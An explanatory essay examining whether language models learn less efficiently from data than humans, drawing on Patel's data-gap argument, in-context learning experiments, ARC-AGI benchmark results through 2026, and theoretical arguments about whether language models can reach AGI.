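### Patel's black hole

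In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that recent progress has come mainly from more and better data, and that models have become only a little more efficient at learning from it. He compares AI's abilities to a galaxy held together by an enormous, invisible black hole of data.

Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a leading model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference close to a millionfold, but that fits only the top of his range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and a millionfold difference would require 200 trillion.

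Patel finds the training after pretraining even more telling. Companies hire hundreds of specialists to demonstrate each skill, even one as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. A model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. He accepts that this can still make money, because a company trains a model once and then uses what it has learned in billions of sessions.

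Patel's best-known comparison is about driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He says that even if we count all 16 years of the teenager's life as training data, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

A rough calculation supports this for Tesla but not for Waymo's road driving. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software in control under supervision. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times the teenager's total. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves. At 20 miles an hour, that is 10 million hours, or about 110 times the teenager's total. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

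Miles driven are a poor measure of the miles needed for training, because most are uneventful and neither company has to train on all of them. A driverless taxi must also be safer than a 17-year-old who has just passed a driving test. Its network has to be small enough to run on a computer in the car, and a larger one might have needed less data.

### Is the comparison fair?

A common objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, so a newborn doesn't start from nothing. Patel replies that the genome is far too small to hold a trained model. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up about 750 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

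This rules out inherited knowledge on the scale of a trained model, but a small amount of inherited knowledge can still greatly reduce the data a learner needs. By the Occam bound, a learner choosing among all 128-bit rules needs about 9,300 examples for 99% accuracy. If it already knows that the rule belongs to a particular group of about a million, it needs about 1,850. Patel suggests that evolution supplied good settings and goals for learning. If so, that would explain why people need less data than language models, but it wouldn't change the size of the gap.

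Sensory input may also explain part of the gap. Patel estimates that sight, sound and touch would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion tokens would be about 1,500 times a total of 10 billion, or 30 times a total of 500 billion. Sensory tokens are very repetitive, though, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next.

Patel argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, agrees that their reasoning ability is often normal but says that they do much worse on language tasks. These cases are strong evidence against any explanation that depends on the amount of visual data, but weaker evidence against explanations that depend on the senses in general, because a blind child still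 handles objects and a deaf child still sees them.

Children can also choose what to learn next, which in theory could greatly reduce the number of examples they need. Suppose a number satisfies a rule if it is at or above some threshold between 1 and 1,000. Ten well-chosen questions are enough to find the threshold, because each can halve the remaining range. Ten random examples typically leave about 180 possible thresholds. Gwern doubts that this explains the gap, because what children choose to explore doesn't look especially informative.

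Prior knowledge probably matters more. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues gave people a simple video game with ladders, keys and spikes. Players usually finished it in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognise them. Removing the familiar meanings of objects hardly affected a learning program they tested on a similar game, because the program had started with no knowledge of what the objects were. Similarly, a teenager who starts driving lessons already knows about roads, momentum and the intentions of pedestrians.

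If earlier experience were the whole explanation, a developer could train a general model on years of video and simulated activity and then teach it to drive in 20 hours. Nobody has shown that this works. Patel adds that language models still need vast amounts of expert data after pretraining, even though they already have plenty of earlier experience. But companies may buy more data than a model needs to learn a task. They may buy 1,000 demonstrations, for example, because the last 900 make the model slightly more reliable. A person's quick learning may be better compared with what a pretrained model can learn from its prompt.

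The brain's size may also explain why people need less data. It has around 100 trillion connections, against perhaps 5 trillion weights in a leading model, and larger models learn more from each token. Patel replies that the scaling laws imply even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed to reach the same loss by only about a factor of ten. With the 2024 constants, the factor is about seven. In the comments on Patel's website, one reader objects that loss is the wrong measure because people would do worse than language models at guessing the next token. Another suggests that a small drop in loss could make a model learn much faster from few examples.

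Experiments with small datasets support Patel's conclusion more directly. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models with 13 million to 1.2 billion weights on 10 to 100 million words. Scores stopped rising or fell once models passed a certain size, which depended on the test and the amount of text. In one comparison, passing each word through the same layers 16 times raised the average score on three tests from 45.1 to 46.2. Kim and colleagues found that stronger weight decay can make larger models useful again, but their best method reduced the text needed by a factor of about five, not thousands.

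The objection that reduces the ratio most is that models store far more information than people do. At Allen-Zhu and Li's two bits per weight, the largest K2-Horizon model could hold up to 750 billion bits. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that a person retains roughly a billion bits over a lifetime. If both figures are right, K2-Horizon processed 33,000 times as many words as a 20-year-old but could hold 750 times as much, which leaves about 44 times as many words per bit. Either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Still, much of the 100,000-fold ratio reflects a breadth of knowledge that no person has, so it greatly exaggerates how inefficiently models learn.

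### Why children speed up

None of these adjustments for breadth or size explains why a small model and a child learn differently from similar amounts of the same kind of language. Frank compared how the two learn words. He used reports from the parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, to examine how quickly the odds that a child says a given word rise with age.

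In his model, the odds that a child says a word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power κ. If every exposure to language counted equally, κ would be 1. For children, it was between 10.6 and 13.3. If a child has a 10% chance of saying a word at 20 months, the chance at 24 months would be 12% with κ at 1 and 43% with κ at 10.6.

Children therefore need fewer exposures as they grow. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' κ stayed close to 1. The thousandth word was not noticeably easier for them to learn than earlier words of similar difficulty.

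Children speed up partly because their memory, attention and pronunciation improve between the ages of one and three. Parents reported what their children said, not what they understood, so easier pronunciation would raise κ even if learning didn't speed up. Children also use words they know to work out new ones. If someone says "the ibex is eating grass", a child who knows the other words can tell that an ibex is an animal.

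Under Michaud's theory, models would need that kind of learning to pick up rare concepts from less data and to gain more from additional data. Frank found no sign of it in small models during pretraining. He didn't test models already trained on trillions of words, which may be much better at using what they know to learn something new.

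## Can a model learn a new concept from a few examples in its prompt?

A pretrained language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This in-context learning is the nearest thing models have to a preschooler's ability to learn the word "ibex" at the zoo. Researchers disagree about whether the examples teach the model a new rule or only indicate which of the rules it learned in training to use.

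### Learning a rule or choosing one

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompt examples as a way to prime a model to select the right background knowledge. Some early experiments supported this view. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models prompts with randomly chosen labels and found that accuracy on many classification tasks hardly fell. If the models had been learning the rule from the examples, wrong labels should have taught them a wrong rule. But a year later Jerry Wei and colleagues found that the largest models followed swapped labels, for example calling positive film reviews "negative", while small models mostly ignored the swap.

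A cleaner test uses a task that was not in the model's training data. Suppose a model was trained only on "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and its prompt shows that 1 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 6. If the model has learned the new rule, it answers 12 when given 4. If it can only choose between the two rules from training, it answers 8, because "multiply by 2" fits the examples better than "multiply by 5".

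Training can favour choosing among known tasks over learning a new one. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that if every training prompt comes from a fixed list of tasks, the best strategy during training is to treat any prompt as an example of one of them. In its experiments, a simple learning method trained on 16 tasks handled new tasks well for a while, but then its answers drifted towards the nearest task on the list. In 2023, however, Allan Raventós and colleagues found that transformers stopped behaving as if they were choosing from a list once their training included enough different tasks.

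### Functions a network has never seen

Nobody can be sure that a concept is missing from trillions of tokens of text, so researchers have trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues gave a transformer prompts that each listed inputs and outputs of a new linear function with 20 random coefficients. The transformer had to predict the output for one more input. Twenty examples determine such a function, just as 20 equations determine 20 unknowns. The transformer was about as accurate as least squares, the standard method.

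The transformer could not have done this by picking a function it had memorized. It saw at most 32 million functions in training, and even the closest of these to a new function would typically leave at least a fifth of the variation in the outputs unexplained. However, every test function was linear, like those in training, so the transformer learned new functions from the prompt, but only of the kind it had been trained on.

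In 2023, Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues tested whether transformers could learn yes-or-no rules about strings of bits from examples in a prompt. The transformers learned simple "and" and "or" rules from almost as few examples as the best possible method needs. They did worse on more complicated rules and no better than chance on parity. A network can learn parities from a prompt only if training has already given it a general method for solving them, and gradient descent has as much trouble finding that method as it has learning parity directly.

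### What "bnik" means

In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) tested language models with an invented number word, "bnik". In this example, it means "less than half". A prompt might say that Alice has 13 of 17 plants, which is not bnik, and that Bob has 7 of 99 trees, which is. The model had to judge a new case from 20 such examples, half of them labeled "yes".

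The team measured a rule's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest formula. "Fewer than 5" has one, "between 5 and 10" has three, and "more than a fifth but less than two thirds" has five. They tested 18 rules at each length, with 1,000 prompts per rule. As the number of operators rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2 72B. Guessing would score 50%. With twenty examples, a learner that knew the rule was a single cut-off would get more than 95% of new cases right, so twenty should be plenty for the simplest rules.

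The decline could mean that models prefer simple rules, as people do, but a model that only chose among familiar concepts would show the same decline. "Less than half" is a familiar concept under a new name, and people write about halves far more often than about the range from a fifth to two thirds.

Formula length doesn't fully explain how hard a concept is to learn either. *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models* (Wang, 2025) found that another model, K2-65B, learned "more than a given fraction" better than "less than a given fraction", although the two formulas are equally long. People also find "less than" harder. A formula's length depends on which operators it may use. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes 65,536 categories that can each be written in at most eight symbols when nine operators are available. With only "or" and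 "not", some of them need 35 symbols.

A model can also get the answers right without working out the rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four open models 100 or 200 examples of rules about attributes that could be low, medium or high, and checked that only one rule fitted each set. The models often predicted new cases well but stated the rule wrongly, usually by including attributes that didn't matter or allowing too many levels. Asking them to reason first didn't reliably help, but training them to state rules of the form "at least two of these conditions hold" did, and the improvement carried over to "and" and "or" rules.

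People also follow grammar rules they can't state, so the models may have learned something new despite this failure. But the failure does suggest that they often relied on something looser than the rule. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, though, and the best evidence on current ones comes from puzzles and games.

### Chollet's definition

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, François Chollet introduced the best-known of these puzzles, ARC-AGI, in the same 2019 paper as his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, the definition is

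intelligence ≈ skill gained × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two systems each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at a game, one after 10 units of practice and the other after 990. Their totals of knowledge plus practice are 20 and 1,000, so the faster learner counts as 50 times as intelligent on that game. A chess program with a built-in winning strategy would score low on this measure, however well it played, because all its skill came from its programmer.

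Prior knowledge is hard to measure, so Chollet tried to make it equal for everyone. His puzzles require only what young children know, such as that objects persist, how to count small numbers, and what makes a shape symmetrical.

### One puzzle

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

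In one of the public practice puzzles, every input is a 3 × 3 grid with some cells in a single colour and the rest black, and every output is a 9 × 9 grid. One input has yellow cells in the top left, top right and bottom middle. Its output has a small copy of this pattern in each of those three positions, and the other six 3 × 3 blocks are black, so it has nine yellow cells in total. An obvious guess is that the output is the same picture at three times the size, but that would give three solid yellow blocks, or 27 yellow cells.

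The rule is therefore to replace every coloured cell with a copy of the whole grid and every black cell with a black block. An input with six coloured cells gives an output with 36. The rule can be stated in one sentence, and most people work it out after a couple of examples, though few will have seen it before.

### How programs learned to solve the puzzles

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Between then and early 2024, language models grew more than 10,000-fold, but the best score rose only to about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). This was good evidence that size alone did little for this kind of learning.

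*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the record then rose to 55.5% within a year. MindsAI, the team with the highest score, trained its model briefly on each test puzzle's own examples before answering. Three example pairs become 24 if the program rotates and reflects them, and swapping colours gives many more. Reasoning models later scored higher, with GPT-5.2 Pro reaching 90.5% in late 2025. That is well above the average person's score of about 64%, which Solim LeGris and colleagues measured on the public evaluation puzzles in 2024.

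By then Chollet's organisation had released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize (2025), at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, so a group of people could solve them all even if no single member did. The 2025 competition winner scored 24%. That December, the company Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles using GPT-5.2, for under $8 per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) called this well beyond human level. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles and that four teams had passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

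Many of the recent gains come from what ARC Prize calls refinement loops, in which a system proposes an answer, checks it and tries again. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an open language model write and run programs that turn each example input into its output. Another copy then inspects and revises the results. The system scored 87% using four modest graphics chips for twelve hours, which is 12 minutes of one chip's time for each of the 240 hidden puzzles.

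The language model mainly makes the search manageable. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger searched for short programs without using a neural network and solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 each.

Other entrants did not pretrain their models on text. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles, and it solved 44% of the original public set. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2. Networks trained by gradient descent can therefore learn a fair number of these rules without pretraining on text.

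### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Players are not told the rules or the goal, but people can solve every game.

The score directly measures sample efficiency because it depends on how many actions the player needs. Each level's score is the ratio of human actions to the player's actions, squared. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, so the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. A model that finished every level but took twice as many actions as people would score 25%. The human action counts come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for skill at puzzles.

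The scores below are from hidden games. In the standard setup, only the notes a model writes carry over from one move to the next. The provider's setup also keeps the model's private reasoning.

| Model | When tested (2026) | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December | 70.3% | 100% |
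| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the provider's setup and maximum reasoning, used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. Instead, it found that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once the model understands how a game works.

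People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, so the same money would have paid for people to finish more than 1,000 games.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. In one game it recorded the lengths of coloured mechanisms and the position of each control, then planned moves in its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2". Extending, retracting and rotating are familiar ideas, but they worked together in a way specific to that game, which Astra had to discover by trying things.

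### Was it the model or the software around it?

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the "harness", the software that passes information between the game and the model. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the harness with the near-perfect result. But the provider's harness contains no hints about the games. It lets the model keep its earlier thoughts, and a person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also play badly.

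OpenAI had made the same point in July about a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored three times as high when it kept its reasoning and could condense long conversations. The very low scores of early 2026 were therefore partly due to forgetting. Reduced forgetting can't explain the later progress, though, because the standard score also rose from under 1% to 62.7% within months.

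### Can the models see the grids?

Another objection is that models fail these tests because they misread the grids, so the failures are weak evidence about whether they can learn rules. Models usually receive a grid as rows of text. In a 64 × 64 grid, a cell and the one directly below it are 64 cells apart in that text, so a vertical line that a person sees at once is scattered across thousands of symbols in the model's input. Mikel Bober-Irizar argued in 2024 that this was why language models did so much worse on larger ARC-AGI-1 grids.

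If that is right, helping models describe the grid should improve their scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models first decide which cells formed objects, then write the game's rules as a program and test its predictions against what happened. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%, with a second try at games where it had scored below 80. But this method also gave Sol a way to test its rules and plan ahead, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better perception.

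The objection is a good reason not to treat the early low scores as proof that models couldn't learn new rules. It is much weaker for current models, which read the same kind of grids and score far higher.

### Practice on similar puzzles

High scores, on the other hand, may come from practice. ARC Prize (2025) found signs that developers had trained models on its puzzles, because the models' reasoning used the right colours for the numbers in a grid even when nobody had told them which colour each number stood for. Vakde also notes that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles appears somewhere in the training puzzles, so a high score on that version doesn't show whether a model learned a new concept or recognised an old one.

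ARC Prize replies that nobody can memorise the games in ARC-AGI-3's final test, because they are hidden. That rules out remembering particular games but not general practice at games of this type. Frieder's system scored 76% on ARC-AGI-3 without its weights being trained on the test games. It learned each game only through its prompt and the notes it kept in files. But one of its selected submissions used a model that had already been trained by reinforcement learning on recordings of the system at work.

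A model with general practice can still learn something new. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) shows how a model can do a long task that was absent from its training by splitting it into familiar steps. The errors add up, so if each of ten steps fails at most 1% of the time, the whole task fails at most 10% of the time. Astra seems to do something similar when it combines familiar movements into the rules of an unfamiliar game. The people who recognised unfamiliar handwritten characters from one example also relied on parts they already knew.

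The strict choosing view therefore looks wrong for the best models of 2026, which can learn new combinations of familiar ideas from a few dozen moves. A model that has to answer straight from its prompt may still be unable to learn concepts with no helpful parts, such as parity. But a model that can run code could solve a noise-free parity by writing a program for Gaussian elimination.

The ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out part of Chollet's definition because it counts a player's actions in the game but not what the player learned beforehand. A language model has read tens of thousands of times as much as any person. Astra needs less experience than people in each new game, but people may still learn more efficiently when earlier experience is counted too.

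It is also unclear how far this ability extends. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, was impressed that Astra builds explicit models of the games it plays. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. The games, by contrast, have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, whose tasks will require new ideas, in early 2027.

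## Do the limits on learning show that language models cannot become AGI?

Some critics think that however well language models do at puzzles and games, the way they learn rules out AGI. They reason roughly as follows:

1. A generally intelligent system must learn new concepts from few examples.
2. Language models need many examples.
3. They need many because of how they learn, not because they are too small or have read too little.
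4. So bigger models and more data will not produce AGI.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts familiar objections to language models by the kind of limit they imply, and finds that many of them, more than expected, depend on claims about learning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, objects that language models lack an internal model of how the world works. A large enough neural network could represent such a model, so his objection depends on whether training on text can produce one.

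### Testing the premises

Whether AGI has to learn from few examples depends partly on the definition, since Chollet's requires it and Hassabis's doesn't.

A common reply to the critics is that enough data and computation can make up for inefficient learning. That works when examples can be gathered quickly. Suppose a model needs 1,000 trials to learn what a person learns from ten. If each trial is a simulated game that lasts a second, the model needs about 17 minutes. If each trial is a six-month experiment in a laboratory that can run ten at once, the person needs six months and the model needs 50 years. AGI would have to learn from few examples when each one takes a long time to obtain, but not in every case.

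Language models need many examples in pretraining, but the best models need far fewer when they learn from their prompts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people do. The gap between models and people in pretraining is also a matter of degree. K2-Horizon processed about 33,000 times as many words as a 20-year-old has encountered, but only about 44 times as many relative to how much each can store. No theorem gives a ratio above which general intelligence becomes impossible, and a learner ten times less efficient than a person might just be expensive.

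There is better evidence that the inefficiency comes from how models learn. According to the scaling laws, even an infinitely large model would still need about a seventh as much text to reach the same loss. Gradient descent also struggles with concepts such as sparse parity, regardless of the network's size.

But developers can change how models learn. Parity becomes easy to learn when the training text includes the intermediate steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The critics' conclusion is therefore plausible if developers only scale up a fixed training recipe, but it doesn't follow for every system they might build from a language model.

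### A claimed proof that AGI is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove something far stronger, that no method can efficiently learn to behave like a person from examples of human behaviour.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many perfect examples as needed. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and they assume that a suitable program exists. The program only has to beat chance at choosing a human-like behaviour by at least 1/n^d, where n is the number of bits that describe a situation and d is some fixed number. If n is 1,000 and d is 2, an advantage of one in a million is enough.

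The proof uses a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022. Someone provides random inputs with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every answer, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Hirahara showed that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can always do it. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

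1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that works.
2. Give it Hirahara's inputs as the "situations" and the answers as the "behaviours".
3. Run it several times and test each resulting program on fresh examples.
4. If one of the programs beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, no program of that length can beat chance.
5. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

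Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "at best decoys" that look like human minds. Members of the team later wrote that the sun would die out before anyone created AGI through machine learning.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out a flaw in the second step. Hirahara's examples don't have to involve people, so a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on them. Solving Dr. Ingenia's problem therefore wouldn't necessarily solve Hirahara's. The proof works only for a method that has to succeed on every source of examples that a fast program could generate.

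Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the same proof to photographs instead of human behaviour. The proof would then show that no computer can learn to classify images in the well-known ImageNet collection, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

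Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real problem must be harder than theirs, because they gave Dr. Ingenia, their imagined engineer, perfect data and a very low target. But they also made the problem harder by requiring the method to work on every source of data. Nobody has shown that human behaviour, the only source that matters here, is one of the hard ones.

Language models also provide a direct test, because the text so far is a situation and the next token is what a person did in it. There are about 100,000 tokens to choose from, so a random guess is right about once in 100,000 tries. GPT-4 typically gave the right token in OpenAI's code a probability of 40%. Van Rooij and colleagues are therefore wrong, for this kind of behaviour, to infer that today's systems fail even their low target. Writing code is only a small part of human behaviour, though, and the theorem is about how the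 difficulty grows as situations become more complex.

Guerzhoy also considers a possible repair to the proof. People can carry out complicated algorithms, such as ciphers, with pen and paper, so human behaviour must contain some rules that are very hard to learn. If the examples include the written steps, however, the rules may become much easier to learn. If the examples leave out both the steps and the secret key, no observer could learn the cipher, and few people would call that a lack of intelligence. Guerzhoy claims that this kind of proof faces serious obstacles, but doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is possible.

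### Would the proof also rule out people?

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking may itself be computationally efficient. They say the hard part is finding a program that behaves like a person, not running it, but evolution and childhood learning together found such programs.

In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks people are physical systems. If no efficient process can produce a human-level mind, then either people appeared through an exponentially unlikely event, or P equals NP and problems that seem intractable have fast solutions. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P differs from NP. A simpler response is to doubt that producing a human-level mind is intractable, since nobody has proved that it is.

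Evolution isn't an exact counterexample to the theorem, because it didn't learn from recorded human behaviour. Children come closer, since they learn languages and customs largely from examples. They inherit an inductive bias that suits the task, but developers can build useful biases into networks too, as they did with those that first did well on ImageNet.

Concepts that people teach one another also can't be as hard to learn as an unbroken cipher. Many people have already learned them, so at least one kind of learner can pick them up from a practical number of examples. Some undiscovered concepts may be as hard as the cipher, but people couldn't learn those from examples either.

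The proof therefore doesn't show a difference between people and machines, though the theorems leave open the narrower possibility that brains can efficiently learn some concepts that gradient descent can't.

### The argument from Solomonoff's predictor

Another argument starts from Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which considers every possible program and which no computer can run exactly. The blog post *Solomonoff Prior and the Inductive Limits of Deep Learning* defines general intelligence as the ability to solve every solvable problem. Any practical learner has to favour some patterns over others, and the post argues that deep learning can't lead to AGI because an opponent can exploit those preferences to design problems that defeat it.

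A simple game shows how such an opponent could work. The learner predicts whether the next digit will be 0 or 1, and the opponent then reveals the other one. If the learner always expects the last digit to repeat, the sequence becomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The learner is wrong every time, even though a child would soon see the pattern.

The same trick defeats any learner that follows a fixed program, because the opponent can run a copy of the program to find out what the learner will predict. The rule that generates the sequence may also be fairly simple, since it consists of the learner's program plus an instruction to do the opposite. Solomonoff's predictor would eventually get the sequence right, after making at most about as many mistakes as the rule has bits.

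So no practical learner is generally intelligent by the post's definition. But if a computer could in principle simulate a brain, people aren't generally intelligent by that definition either. Poker players and generals try to exploit their opponents' habits, but they can't run an exact copy of the other side. The argument is therefore better evidence that the definition is demanding than that deep learning is limited.

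### Abilities that may stay missing

These objections don't apply to a weaker claim made by Steven Byrnes. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he predicted that language models would level off before they could transform the world. In June 2026 he added that he regretted the word "plateau".

Byrnes's new comparison was with Stockfish, a chess program. Each new version easily beats the last, but nobody expects Stockfish to take over the world. On a test of half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, it would level off at 50% because it can't answer the trivia. Byrnes thinks that language models may likewise keep getting better at some things while staying bad at others, and that the missing abilities are important enough to stop them from transforming the world.

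Rising benchmark scores can't refute this unless the benchmarks test the missing abilities. Byrnes doesn't explain in the post what those abilities are, because he worries that his reasons, if right, could help someone build dangerous AI sooner. His position is consistent, but it gives other people little to evaluate.

He did give one hint in a comment on the 2023 post. He had come to believe that reinforcement learning was necessary for dangerous abilities, and that the small amount developers then used to adjust finished chatbots didn't count. By mid-2025 xAI was using nearly as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Byrnes still stood by the post a year later, so he evidently doesn't think the added reinforcement learning supplied everything that was missing.

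The claim also depends on what counts as a language model. A reader of the post separated three versions of it:

- Today's models, made bigger, will never become AGI.
- A transformer trained to predict text will never become AGI, though one trained in another way might.
- A transformer language model will never become AGI, though a language model with a different design or training process might.

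The first two are already less relevant because developers now combine text prediction with reinforcement learning and software that lets a model keep notes.

To make such claims testable, *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) asks sceptics to name in advance something that language models will never do, and to change their minds if a model does it. Physical laws explain why no hot-air balloon can reach the moon, but nobody has found a comparable law that limits language models. Carlini, a security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, had earlier expectations that turned out to be wrong, including a belief that models trained to predict the next token couldn't stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Carlini still expected some fundamental obstacle but had no idea what it would be.

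Tsvi Benson-Tilman, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks that language models lack the ability to create new concepts. He thinks they learn partial versions of concepts already in their training data, and that further training mostly adds more of these partial versions. People, by contrast, keep revising their concepts and inventing new ones.

Benson-Tilman sees poor sample efficiency mainly as a symptom. A person who does well after reading a few books must have a powerful way of learning, so their performance is good evidence that they can also come up with new ideas. A model that does equally well after reading trillions of words might have done so without a powerful way of learning, so its performance is weaker evidence that it can come up with new ideas.

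He also doubts that progress on some kinds of research will be enough to speed up the rest. Suppose an AI project takes 100 hours, half for programming and half for finding new ideas. If AI makes the programming 50 times as fast, the project takes 51 hours. Making the programming another ten times as fast saves less than one more hour. The argument holds only if AI can't help much with finding ideas, which is the point in dispute.

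### Ruthenis's predictions

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), the LessWrong writer Thane Ruthenis made a similar argument but included testable predictions. He wrote that language models could solve problems whose solutions were in their training data, along with close variants, but not much else. He expected them to become useful tools but not AGI.

| Prediction in March 2025 | What had happened by December 2026 |
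|---|---|
| GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4 | Many users were disappointed, but reasoning training made GPT-5 much better at mathematics |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring only subtle improvements | GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% |
| A model would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025 | GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of the easier problems that December |
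| Reinforcement learning would not help much on tasks whose results are hard to check | METR found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks |
| Reports of models innovating on their own would prove misleading or cherry-picked | An OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems |

Ruthenis was right that larger pretraining runs would bring OpenAI little for a while, and that models would stay uneven. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

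His larger mistake was to underestimate what developers could achieve with existing methods. His prediction about FrontierMath was instead too optimistic, because he thought the test was easier than it was. He also allowed for one exception, writing that his other predictions might no longer hold if language models "solved" mathematics.

### New mathematics and new concepts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on those 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that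 a computer can check. In November researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

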